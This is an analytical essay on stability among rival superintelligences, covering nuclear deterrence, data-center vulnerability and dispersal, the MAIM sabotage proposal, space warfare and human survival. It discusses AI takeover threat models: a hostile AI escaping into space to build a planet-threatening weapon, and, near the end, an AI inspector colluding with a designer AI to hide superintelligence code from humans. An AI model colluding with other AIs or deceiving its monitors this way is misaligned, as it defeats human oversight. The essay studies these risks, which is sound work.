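Each measure might look sensible to the country that adopts it. Suppose a government sees a 10% chance that a rival will disarm it within five years. An automatic launch system would remove that risk but would have a 1% chance each year of starting a war by mistake, or about 5% over five years, so the government builds it. If its rival reasons the same way, the chance that one of the two systems starts a war by mistake within five years is almost 10%, about the same as the risk each government was trying to avoid.

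The danger begins before any country can carry out a disarming strike, because governments react to what they expect. Pimpale thinks countries that fear losing their deterrent would build more weapons, allow less time for decisions and threaten each other's satellites. They might also sabotage a rival's AI projects before its lead grew too large. In Powell's theory of war, a country that is falling behind has reason to act while it still can.

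Whether this happens could depend on how visible the leader's progress is. Winter-Levy points out that rivals would notice new missile defenses or sensors spread across the ocean, and could respond. But an AI that suddenly became better at analyzing existing satellite images might give no outward sign. Its owner would know it could find a rival's launchers, while the rival would still think they were hidden. A rival could also wrongly believe that such a breakthrough had happened.

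Rehman compares this with 1949, when American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Even then, some senior officials didn't want to believe the evidence. He doubts anyone will have an equally clear sign that a rival has built a superintelligence.

Uncertainty might also make countries more cautious. According to Pimpale's longer piece, a secret US study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos, but the United States didn't attack. This is encouraging, though human leaders can picture a nuclear war much more clearly than defeat in an AI race. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if they expected a rival to become permanently dominant within months.

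### Evidence that would decide between these views

Nuclear powers could test much of this on their own forces. A government could give its best AI all the data a rival might collect and ask it to find the country's own submarines and launchers, while their crews use AI to hide. The most useful measure would be how many the AI could track continuously, since a submarine spotted once a day is still hard to hit. Repeating the test with better AI on both sides would show whether the improvements help the search or the crews more.

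The test could cover the unequal case by giving the hiders AI that is one, two or three years older than the finders'. If the hiders stayed hidden with a three-year disadvantage, Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case for simple countermeasures would look much stronger. If they failed with a one-year disadvantage, even a major nuclear power could lose its deterrent by falling slightly further behind in AI. Governments would probably keep the results secret, but a country that learned its submarines were detectable could act on the warning.

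Costs would be easier to track from public information. Pimpale's prediction depends on AI cutting the cost of satellites, drones and interceptors faster than rivals can add missiles and decoys. If launch companies that used AI heavily were still spending nearly as much per rocket in the early 2030s as they do now, his timetable would look too short. If their costs had fallen tenfold, governments would have reason to worry even while every existing arsenal still worked.

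## How hard it is to destroy an AI's data centers and copies

Unlike a country, an AI can't keep fighting after losing its computers. To absorb an attack and strike back, it needs an intact copy of itself, enough chips and electricity to run that copy, and weapons or machines that can still reach the attacker. To recover, it also needs large training clusters and a supply of new chips. The software is easy to copy, but everything else takes a long time to replace, and much of it is hard to hide.

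### What is concentrated and what is easy to copy

A model's abilities are in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, which developers store as files. Wildeford and Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal such files if it wanted to. But files are also easy to copy, so an AI's owner can protect it by putting backups in a hundred vaults at little cost. Running copies are more exposed because each needs working chips, but they can move to any data center with suitable ones.

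The large clusters can't move. Epoch AI estimates their size from satellite images, permits and other public evidence. In late November 2026 the five largest by power were:

| Site | Power for computing (megawatts) | Computing capacity (equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 |
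| Meta Prometheus | 676 | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 |

These five have 28% of the power capacity at the 99 sites that Epoch covers. Their true share is lower, because Epoch misses many small data centers. An attacker would have only a few targets if it wanted to stop the largest training runs. To stop every running copy, it would also have to hit the other 94 sites and an unknown number of smaller ones.

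Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. According to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Some sites in China are much smaller. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Destroying Colossus 2 would therefore eliminate about 14 times as much computing as destroying the Horinger site.

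An attacker can disable a data center without hitting its chips by shutting down its power or cooling. Chip supply is another weak point. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think a powerful state could cut a rival off from the most advanced AI chips for months or even years, because the chips' supply chains are easy to disrupt.

### Data centers under attack in 2026

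On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that two of the three "availability zones" in AWS's UAE region went offline. Cloud companies keep these zones apart so that one fault doesn't stop them all, but the separation gave little protection against drone attacks on two of them in one day.

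According to Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Council on Foreign Relations), AWS concluded in September that it could not recover data that customers had stored only at two of the damaged sites. Most customers had restored their operations elsewhere from backups or from copies they could still reach.

Martin wrote after Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex in October. The sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which use American-designed chips that Russia can't easily replace.

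A Russian attack destroyed a Ukrainian company's data center in Kyiv on September 23, Stokel-Walker reports in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Ukrainian reprint of a *Scientific American* article. Only about one in 20 of the company's clients lost service, because it had already reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

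In these cases, backups saved data and services but not buildings or chips. The attacks are weaker evidence of how data centers with strong drone defenses would fare, and a superintelligence would presumably build such defenses.

After Iranian attacks, the UAE is changing its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, which will now probably become a network of data centers across the country, some possibly underground, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* lists other options, including interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. These details come from anonymous sources, and the Emirati company leading the project said work was progressing as planned.

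### What dispersal adds

Suppose an AI runs on 20 sites, and an attack has a 90% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of losing all of them is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

If Colossus 2's power capacity were split among 20 sites, each would have about 62 megawatts. Epoch says data centers below 100 megawatts are harder to find, so splitting up its data centers could also help an AI hide.

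But the sites might share a weakness, such as a flaw in the software that controls them all. If the attacker has a 50% chance of exploiting a flaw that disables every site, and otherwise attacks them one by one, the chance of total loss is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.12 ≈ 56%

Doubling the number of sites hardly helps if the shared flaw remains:

| | No shared flaw | 25% chance of a shared flaw | 50% chance of a shared flaw |
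|---|---|---|---|
| **20 sites** | 12% | 34% | 56% |
| **40 sites** | 1.5% | 26% | 51% |

With a 50% chance of a shared flaw, an AI with 20 sites would gain much more from halving that chance than from building 20 more sites. It could lower the chance by using different software, chips and power systems at different sites. Every site would still run the same model, though, so some shared weaknesses would probably remain. Copies kept offline would be safe from hacking, but they couldn't act until someone or something started them.

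### Why a surviving copy may not be able to retaliate

In the example without a shared flaw, the AI has an 88% chance of keeping at least one of its 20 sites. But on average only two survive, and the chance that at least five do is about 4%. If the AI needed a quarter of its computers to organize a counterattack, it would usually survive but almost never be able to retaliate.

A copy on a disk in a vault is an even weaker deterrent. To retaliate, it would need chips, electricity and something that can harm the attacker, and the attacker may by then control the power grid and the chip factories. The copy might let the AI return one day, which could matter a great deal to the AI. But it doesn't give the AI a secure second strike, because it can't inflict unacceptable damage.

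Recovery could also take too long. If 10% of an AI's computing capacity survived and then doubled every seven months, the pace at which the largest sites have grown, the AI would need about 23 months to regain its original capacity. An undamaged rival that started with the same capacity and grew at the same rate would still be ten times larger.

Retaliation doesn't always require much computing, though. An AI could hide 1,000 drones with orders to attack its rival's data centers if they lost contact with the AI. The drones could strike back even if every copy of the AI were destroyed. But an accidental loss of communications could then start a war. Automatic systems for launching nuclear weapons create the same danger.

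The drones would also threaten a rival less if it had dispersed its own data centers. If they could destroy five sites, a rival with five would lose them all, but a rival with 20 would lose only a quarter of its capacity. Dispersal helps each AI survive to retaliate, but it also reduces the damage each would suffer from the other's retaliation.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

An AI would want its data centers to survive any attack, but Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for preventing a dangerous race to superintelligence, depends on attacks succeeding. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed it in March 2025.

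The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that no major power would stand by while a rival built a superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it, which could threaten every country. States would therefore threaten to sabotage any project that came too close, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage them all from racing.

A state would escalate in steps, starting with espionage to learn how far a rival had progressed. It might then covertly degrade the rival's training runs. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them. The last resort would be a wider conflict that threatened things unrelated to AI. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives examples of intermediate and more extreme steps, from secretly hiring criminals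 to cut fiber-optic cables to exploding nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics across a wide area.

MAIM relies mostly on denial, although its name recalls mutual assured destruction. A state would disable a rival's project before it succeeded rather than punish the rival afterward, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM therefore needs neither a secure second strike nor proof of who carried out the sabotage.

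MAIM needs data centers that saboteurs can damage. Hendrycks and Khoja think current ones are vulnerable because they cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to fit easily underground. Most AI companies also have weak security, and fixing all these problems would take time and money that competitors could spend on better AI. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM could recommend building data centers far from cities and military bases, so that attacks would kill fewer people, and could oppose the strictest level of cybersecurity for AI companies.

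### When vulnerability stops being useful

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, objects to this reliance on vulnerability. He argues that MAIM reverses what kept the peace in the Cold War, when neither superpower could benefit from striking first because the other's nuclear weapons would survive. Under MAIM, each side stays ready to strike first.

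Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also proposes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, so that neither side could expect to escape retaliation. He thinks a sudden leap to dominance is unlikely, since superintelligence will probably arrive gradually and in some fields before others. If he is wrong about this, the same protections could shelter a project that is about to overtake all the others.

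The two plans apply to different situations. Before anyone has a superintelligence, vulnerable data centers let rivals stop a dangerous project. Once several superintelligences exist, the same vulnerability rewards whichever AI attacks first. Take two equally strong AIs and the contest success function from the discussion of leads, with *m* equal to 2. If a surprise attack destroys 90% of a rival's computing capacity, the attacker has 100 units left to its rival's 10, and its chance of winning is

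100² / (100² + 10²) ≈ 99%

An AI that is struck first has a 1% chance of winning, against 99% for the attacker, so the first-strike advantage is 98 percentage points. By Fearon's condition, a deal between them is stable only if their combined losses from war would be worth at least 98% of what they are fighting over. If hardening and dispersal limited the damage from a surprise attack to 20%, the attacker's chance would be 61% and the first-strike advantage 22 points. Losses worth 11% of the prize to each side would then be enough to make a deal stable.

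States could in principle keep data centers vulnerable now and protect them later, but they would have to start the work early. If protecting a country's data centers takes two years and the final push to superintelligence takes one, the work has to begin a year before the push, while rivals can still stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy hardening combined with a refusal to negotiate as evidence of hostile intent.

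Protecting data centers is most dangerous if only one side does it, because that side could then sabotage its rival without fearing sabotage in return. Two sides could reduce the danger by adding protection in small steps at the same pace, provided each could see what the other was doing.

### Why sabotage might not stop a project

#### Seeing what a rival is doing

Outsiders can already find many of the largest sites. Epoch says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. But outsiders can't tell from a building's size what its chips are doing. Wildeford and Delaney warn that future projects could hide underground or spread their training across many places, and that rivals might misjudge even a visible project.

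The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, raises a related problem in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Developers can't reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and they can improve a model considerably after training it. A foreign government would know even less. MAIM's supporters hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat.

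Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already have good reason to spy on AI developers, and that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous. This doesn't solve the practical problem that MAIM's threats depend on a state recognizing a dangerous project in time.

#### Deciding when to act

AI progresses in many small steps, unlike a nuclear launch, which is a single, unmistakable event. Wildeford and Delaney think a country could therefore keep advancing without ever giving its rivals a clear reason to attack.

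Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which AIs conduct AI research with no human involvement. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat.

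A vague threshold can work if the target already knows that some responses are likely. It works less well for a threat that no government has made. MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at advanced chip manufacturing or the concentration of chips in data centers. Rivals could more easily see when someone crossed that line, but an earlier line would also delay useful AI.

#### Acting before it is too late

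David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks. A state that needed four weeks to recognize one, two to decide what to do and two to attack would be too late to stop any project that finished in less than eight weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They add that inspections could support earlier red lines if that time turns out to be shorter.

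If progress is much slower, rivals may keep up and have no reason to attack. Delaney thinks a period of months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond.

#### Doing enough damage

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers closely watch a model as it trains and can return to a saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, likely affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In war games that MIRI's author took part in, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly.

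Mazarr thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Epoch's figures support part of this objection. Destroying the five largest sites would leave about 72% of the power capacity that Epoch tracks. But the attack could disrupt the largest training runs, and a six-month delay might be enough for the attacker.

Sabotage might also work without destroying much. Delaney points out that China could insert hidden malicious code into an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and the United States might then be afraid to use the model for military purposes. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state that has to protect itself against sabotage would have less to spend on research.

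#### Risking a larger war

Even an effective attack could leave the attacker worse off. Wildeford and Delaney note that the US nuclear policy of 2018 did not rule out a nuclear response to a damaging cyberattack. China might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once governments understand the stakes, and regard a bid for total dominance as the real act of aggression.

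Delaney tried to estimate the overall odds, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gave a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China will launch attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens too, a 60% chance that the United States will back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

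His 25% is the chance that China's attacks slow AI by at least six months and the United States backs down. He describes it as the chance of the delay, but his first two steps already include the delay and have a combined chance of 42%. On his numbers, that leaves a 17% chance that the attacks cause the delay and the United States refuses to back down, which could be the most dangerous outcome.

### Checking that nobody is breaking out

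Either plan might be safer if each side could check that the other isn't preparing a sudden bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja mention two possible methods, AI-assisted data center inspections and chips that can prove where they are.

A trusted server can check a chip's location by timing how long the chip takes to answer a signal. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond can be no more than 150 kilometers away. Other hardware could record how a chip is being used, or limit how many chips can work together, so that a state can show that it isn't running a forbidden training project. Such hardware-enabled guarantees could support agreements to preserve the balance of power.

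Inspectors could detect a forbidden project without checking every chip. If 2% of a country's declared chips were working on one, an inspector who examined 200 chosen at random would have a 98% chance of finding at least one of those chips. But random checks can't find chips that a country hasn't declared, so inspectors would also need records from chip factories and some way to detect a secret factory. A superintelligence might be able to subvert the hardware itself, so inspections are probably most useful before one exists.

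Location checks also create a problem for AIs that already deter each other, because a rival that knows where every chip is has a list of targets. This helps MAIM but weakens an AI that relies on hiding to survive. A less precise system could confirm how many chips each side has and roughly which region they are in, which would still limit secret build-ups without showing an attacker exactly where to strike.

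### What governments and developers could test

A developer could shut down 90% of its data centers in an exercise and measure how long the rest took to restore its most important systems. It could then repeat the test with no outside electricity and no new chips. The developer would learn whether the surviving copies could do anything useful within hours, or only after months of rebuilding.

Researchers could also train the same model at one large site and across 20 smaller, distant ones, then compare the time and cost. If dispersed training took only slightly longer, MAIM would be a much weaker deterrent, because saboteurs would have to find and damage many small targets. If it took several times as long, the largest sites would remain worth attacking.

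To test whether hidden data centers can be found, a government could set up a few 60-megawatt data centers disguised as ordinary industrial sites and ask its own intelligence analysts to look for them. To test for shared flaws, security teams could attack data centers that use different chips and software and count how often a method that worked on one also worked on the others.

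## Whether expansion into space favors the defender

Missiles can reach data centers anywhere on Earth. Space offers AIs far more room to spread out, but also far more energy for building weapons, since only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output reaches the Earth. Whether this favors the attacker or the defender depends mostly on how far apart the rivals are. For years or decades after the first AIs leave Earth, they would share one solar system, which light crosses in hours. Much later they might hold separate stars or galaxies, and an attack could take years or millions of years to arrive.

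### Escaping to build a larger weapon

An AI that couldn't win on Earth might leave and come back stronger. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* imagines a hostile AI that builds a laser with a beam wider than the Earth, or steers an asteroid large enough to cause human extinction. The argument depends on four conditions:

- Several superintelligences exist, because nobody used an early lead to prevent hostile ones.
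- The defending AIs answer to humans who don't settle space. A police force or military alliance, for instance, might have no mandate to do so.
- A hostile AI escapes into space.
- It can gather enough resources there to build a decisive weapon.

The post concludes that offense wins if all four conditions hold. It also concludes that, in general, defenders must control enough resources to defeat any weapon that someone could build from the resources the defenders leave unused. Defenders would therefore have to expand into space too. This recreates the security dilemma, because an AI that mines asteroids to guard against such a weapon also gains the means to build one.

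Defending against an asteroid attack is much easier for an AI that already has sensors and spacecraft far from Earth, and may be impossible for one that has neither. Suppose an asteroid will miss the Earth by a million kilometers in ten years. Ignoring gravity, an attacker has to change its speed by about 3 meters per second to hit the center of the Earth. A defender that notices immediately only has to shift it by the Earth's radius, which takes 2 centimeters per second, about 160 times less. A defender that notices a month before impact needs 2.4 meters per second, almost as much as the attacker, and has to reach the asteroid in time.

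A reader of the post doubted that the laser would survive long enough to fire, because a thin structure thousands of kilometers wide is fragile and an AI on Earth could wreck it with a cheap projectile. The reader expected Earth to have the advantage until industry in space could draw on much more energy. The post's author replied that the hostile AI could build farther out. The extra distance makes a laser harder to use, because its beam spreads, but it doesn't weaken an asteroid strike.

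### Whether the first to settle space keeps it

Whoever dominates the solar system might also decide who gets the star systems beyond it. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that star systems appear to be defense-dominant. Since nothing travels faster than light, a first mover could start settling them before anyone could intercept its ships. If they are easier to defend than to attack, the first division of them might last indefinitely.

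Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) adds that this could happen soon after an intelligence explosion. It estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build industry on arrival.

That estimate also suggests that an AI could launch its ships without controlling the whole Sun. An AI that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output would collect the equivalent of an hour of its full output in about six weeks. Unless the leader could stop its rivals' launches, several AIs might send out ships within months of each other.

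A head start also matters less if the follower has faster ships. Suppose the leader's ships travel at 90% of the speed of light, and a rival launches a year later at 99%. They reach a star 10 light-years away at almost the same time, but the rival reaches a star 100 light-years away about nine years earlier. The leader keeps its advantage over long distances only if its ships travel so close to the speed of light that no rival's ships can be much faster.

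The leader might instead try to keep its rivals from reaching space by filling the orbit around Earth with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) finds this unlikely to work. A rocket spends about eight minutes in the most crowded region, so the current risk of debris destroying it is about one in two million. Even if an accidental chain of collisions made space 500,000 times more dangerous, about 78% of launches would get through.

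Deliberately released debris would be worse. Under the research note's pessimistic formula, which assumes that every hit is fatal, 10,000 metric tons of millimeter-sized particles would destroy about four in five unshielded rockets. But shielding could stop many of the particles, and launching that much material quickly or secretly would be hard.

It is less clear whether attackers or defenders would win a fight inside the solar system. An article in Inkstick argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance in Earth's orbit toward defense. Large permanent structures may be more vulnerable than these constellations. According to Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* (2016), the astrobiologist Charles Cockell thinks space settlements are so fragile that mutually assured destruction might keep the peace. A hole in a colony's airtight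 dome could kill thousands. AIs don't need air, but their solar collectors and radiators would also be hard to armor.

Beliefs about the balance between offense and defense could make the world less stable. Townsend (2018), in the US military journal article *Space*, points out that armed forces buy weapons to suit the balance they think exists, and that those purchases reinforce the belief. AIs that expected attackers to have the advantage in orbit might likewise build so many offensive weapons that attackers gained it.

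### War between galaxies

The case for defense is much stronger at greater distances. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, made this case in his November 2025 essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*. He imagined two civilizations run by AIs, one in the Milky Way and the other in the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away. Each can use the energy of its entire galaxy and has nothing left to invent.

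Millidge concluded that the attacker would have to spend far more than the defender, and would almost never wipe out a defender that had prepared. He also concluded that the war would last millions of years and leave both sides worse off. He warned that he isn't a physicist and could be wrong about particular points.

Rob Wiblin went through the argument in an 80,000 Hours episode on war in space. There are three main weapons:

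- **Lasers** give no warning, because nothing can outrun their light. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive.
- **Relativistic projectiles**, which are objects moving at close to the speed of light, can steer toward a target as they approach. One kilogram at 90% of the speed of light carries as much energy as a 28-megaton bomb. However, the defender may see them coming and only has to push them slightly off course.
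- **Invasion ships** can conquer territory, but they have to slow down first.

Attacking ships would need a lot of fuel to slow down when they arrive. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's explanation that the attacker can't count on finding equipment at the destination to stop its ships, so they have to carry their own braking fuel. A ship traveling at 10% of the speed of light, with an exhaust speed of 3% of the speed of light, would need about 27 tons of fuel for every ton it delivered. While braking, it would also have to point its exhaust at the enemy, possibly for thousands of years.

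The defender would do best to avoid presenting fixed targets. Wiblin describes taking hydrogen from stars to fuel billions of habitats that change course at random. The defender would also build sensors far outside the galaxy, spread dust in the path of projectiles, and hide weapons for retaliation. It would have to find and destroy any self-replicating machines that slipped through, because these could build up enemy industry inside its territory.

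Under these conditions, even an AI that only wanted paperclips would make more of them by staying at home. Millidge allowed that an attacker might still hate its rival enough to accept the losses, or could catch a young civilization before it had prepared.

#### How far a laser beam spreads

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous review of the essay's physics, raises nine objections, although it thinks the conclusion is probably right. One of the most serious is that laser beams spread. Millidge expected lasers to hit targets a few hundred kilometers wide in another galaxy. The radius of the spot that a laser makes at its target is about

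*r* = 1.22 × *λ* × *L* / *D*

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *L* the distance and *D* the width of the laser's aperture, the opening that the light leaves through. For a wavelength of 1 micrometer and an aperture of 1 kilometer, the results are as follows. The last column gives the warning from a projectile at 90% of the speed of light, if the defender sees the launch:

| Distance to target | Time light takes | Radius of laser spot | Warning of a projectile |
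|---|---|---|---|
| Earth to the Sun | 8 minutes | 180 meters | 55 seconds |
| Nearest star beyond the Sun | 4.2 years | 49,000 kilometers, nearly 8 times the Earth's radius | Under 6 months |
| Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million years | 29 billion kilometers, about 190 times the distance from Earth to the Sun | About 280,000 years |

Within the solar system, the laser helps the attacker against fixed targets, because it can concentrate its power on a single data center. A spacecraft can still dodge, because about 17 minutes pass between the attacker seeing it and the beam arriving. In that time, accelerating at only a ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity would move the spacecraft 500 meters, well outside the beam's spot.

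Laser beams spread out between galaxies, which helps the defender, but less than the review suggests. Wiblin estimates that a whole galaxy could aim 10³⁵ watts at one target. If that power came from a vast number of separate kilometer-wide lasers, everything inside the spot would still receive light about 28,000 times as intense as sunlight at the Earth, which a planet would not survive for long.

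A moving habitat would probably escape the beam. If it changed its speed by 1 kilometer per second just after the attacker saw it, it could be 17 light-years from its expected position when the beam arrived. The attacker would have to cover about 30 million spots to be sure of hitting it. At an hour per spot, that would take about 3,400 years for one habitat out of billions.

An attacker could narrow the spot to a few hundred kilometers with a wider aperture. The review says the aperture would have to be 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ meters wide, but its own formula gives about 10¹¹ meters, two-thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun. The review also says that lasers spread across a galaxy can't coordinate during a battle, because signals between them travel no faster than light. Light crosses 10¹¹ meters in under six minutes, so this doesn't rule out an array around a single star. However, a narrower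 beam covers less space, which makes it worse for finding moving habitats.

#### Whether the other objections matter

The review estimates that deflecting a billion-kilogram projectile would take about 10²⁰ joules, which it considers a large amount of energy. But accelerating it to 90% of the speed of light takes about 10²⁶ joules, a million times more. The defender keeps this advantage as long as it sees the projectile early enough.

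That is difficult because a projectile this fast arrives soon after the light that reveals it. To start pushing it when it is one light-hour away, the defender has to spot it 19 light-hours away. At 99% of the speed of light, that distance rises to 199 light-hours. The review also notes that dispersed habitats give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones. This heat is little help in aiming lasers, since the attacker's information is millions of years old, but it could guide a projectile on its final approach.

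Ships could brake with magnetic or light-driven sails instead of fuel. An invasion would then take far fewer resources, but the defender would still have warning because, according to both Millidge and the review, sails would be visible too. The review also rejects Millidge's idea of sheltering behind giant black holes, because they bend light and can focus it on whatever lies behind them.

Its most important objection is that Millidge assumed two equal rivals. If attacking takes ten times the resources that defending does, an attacker with twenty times the defender's resources can still win. Assuming equal rivals is reasonable only if space was originally settled fairly evenly, or if many other powers would resist a conqueror.

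Neighboring stars would be harder to defend than galaxies, and AIs from Earth would settle them before other galaxies. Defenders would get months of warning instead of hundreds of thousands of years, and a star's solar collectors would be large, fixed targets. But an attacker would have to wait years to learn whether its strike had worked. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) argues that no interstellar attack can be certain to succeed, and that building weapons for retaliation will always be much easier than carrying out a perfect first strike. An attacker might therefore face retaliation from hidden survivors decades after it thought it had won.

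### Whether a shaky balance could become stable

A balance that is dangerous on Earth could become much safer if the rivals survived long enough to spread out. At a 2% yearly risk of collapse, the rate used earlier in the argument from permanence, a balance has a 55% chance of lasting 30 years. If several AIs could establish themselves around different stars in that time, the distance between them could then lower the risk.

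Expansion into space would have to lower the risk of the balance collapsing enormously. For a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, a balance can have an average yearly risk of collapse of only about one in ten billion. A few dangerous decades early on would use up much of the 10% total risk this allows, so the later period would have to be almost free of risk.

Defense would also have to keep its advantage until nothing important was left to invent. Forethought notes that past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, were temporary. Millidge's conclusion depends on nobody finding a way to travel faster than light or create unlimited energy. An AI that discovered either could end a balance that had lasted a million years.

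Defenders would also have to stay vigilant. Moving habitats use energy less efficiently than collectors around a star, and sensors have to keep working even if no attack comes for millions of years. An AI that abandoned its defenses to grow faster would become the kind of target that Millidge thought a rival could destroy with few resources.

Distance also doesn't protect against messages. *Space settlement and the time of perils* suggests that distance might remove reasons to fight, much as the Amazon may have helped keep the peace in South America. But misaligned AI or a harmful ideology could still spread at the speed of light. A rival whose fleet would take millions of years to arrive might be able to attack with a single transmission that exploits a flaw in the receiver's software. Defenders could refuse to process anything from outside, but they would then be unable to trade, negotiate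 or warn each other.

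## Whether a balance among AIs leaves humans alive

Distance might eventually protect AIs from one another, but it would do little to protect people, most of whom would still live on Earth. Whether humans survive a balance among AIs depends on whether any of the AIs cares about them, and on what the others would lose by harming them.

### Several chances instead of one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, whose lag-attack-defense model estimates how likely a balance is, also argue that a balance would be safer for humans than a singleton. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned. Under a singleton, humans would then have a 10% chance of a good outcome. In a large population of AIs, about a tenth would almost certainly be aligned, so humans would have powerful advocates.

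If power were split evenly among the AIs, a 10% chance of a future that suits humans might be as good on average as a near-certain tenth of that future. But for people who mainly want to survive, the near-certain tenth is much better.

The argument is weaker when there are only a few AIs. With ten, the chance that at least one is aligned is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Even this assumes that each AI's chance is independent of the others'. If ten developers all used the same training method, it might work for all ten AIs or for none, and the chance that it worked for at least one would be 10%, the same as with a singleton. Demski's doubt that more companies would mean more variety applies here too. If there is a 50% chance that the ten AIs all succeed or fail together, and their chances are otherwise independent, the figure is about 38%.

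One aligned AI may also not be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that humans could survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs were aligned, and the result depends heavily on how large that is:

| Aligned AIs needed, out of ten | If their chances are independent | If all ten share one fate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 10% |
| 3 | 7% | 10% |

If humans need three of ten AIs as allies, their chances would be slightly better with a singleton. Larger populations make the result more predictable, but not always better. Among 100 independent AIs, there is a 98% chance that at least five are aligned, but only a 0.2% chance that at least 20 are.

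Aligned AIs may also start late, because aligning an AI takes time. If each aligned AI had only a 50% chance of surviving long enough to help, the chance of having at least one ally among the ten would fall from 65% to 40%. The delay would also hurt humans in a race to become the singleton, because an aligned AI would be less likely to win.

A comment on *Making deals with early schemers*, a post about bargaining with misaligned AIs, suggests changing the training data and its order from one generation of AI to the next, so that misaligned AIs would be less likely to share goals with their successors. This might stop them from working together, but it wouldn't produce more aligned AIs if the training method itself caused the misalignment.

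#### Humans as coalition partners

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that humans might have influence even if most AIs were misaligned, much as small states gain influence by joining coalitions. Suppose two rival AIs hold 45 and 40 units of resources and humans hold 15. Whichever AI the humans join will have more resources than the other, so both AIs have reason to seek human support.

This influence may not last. If both AIs double their resources every year while human resources stay the same, the AIs have 90 and 80 units after one year, and humans can still tip the balance. After two years they have 180 and 160, and even with human help the weaker AI has only 175.

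### How misaligned AIs could divide the gains

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals and predicts that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". He argues that agreements between superintelligences may depend on each one understanding the others' code, which humans can't do reliably.

The same problem affects plans to use AIs as checks on each other. In a version of Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs tiny machines and a second AI inspects the designs for humans. The designer's blueprint contains hidden code for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two AIs. The inspector understands the code and approves the design, while the humans see nothing wrong.

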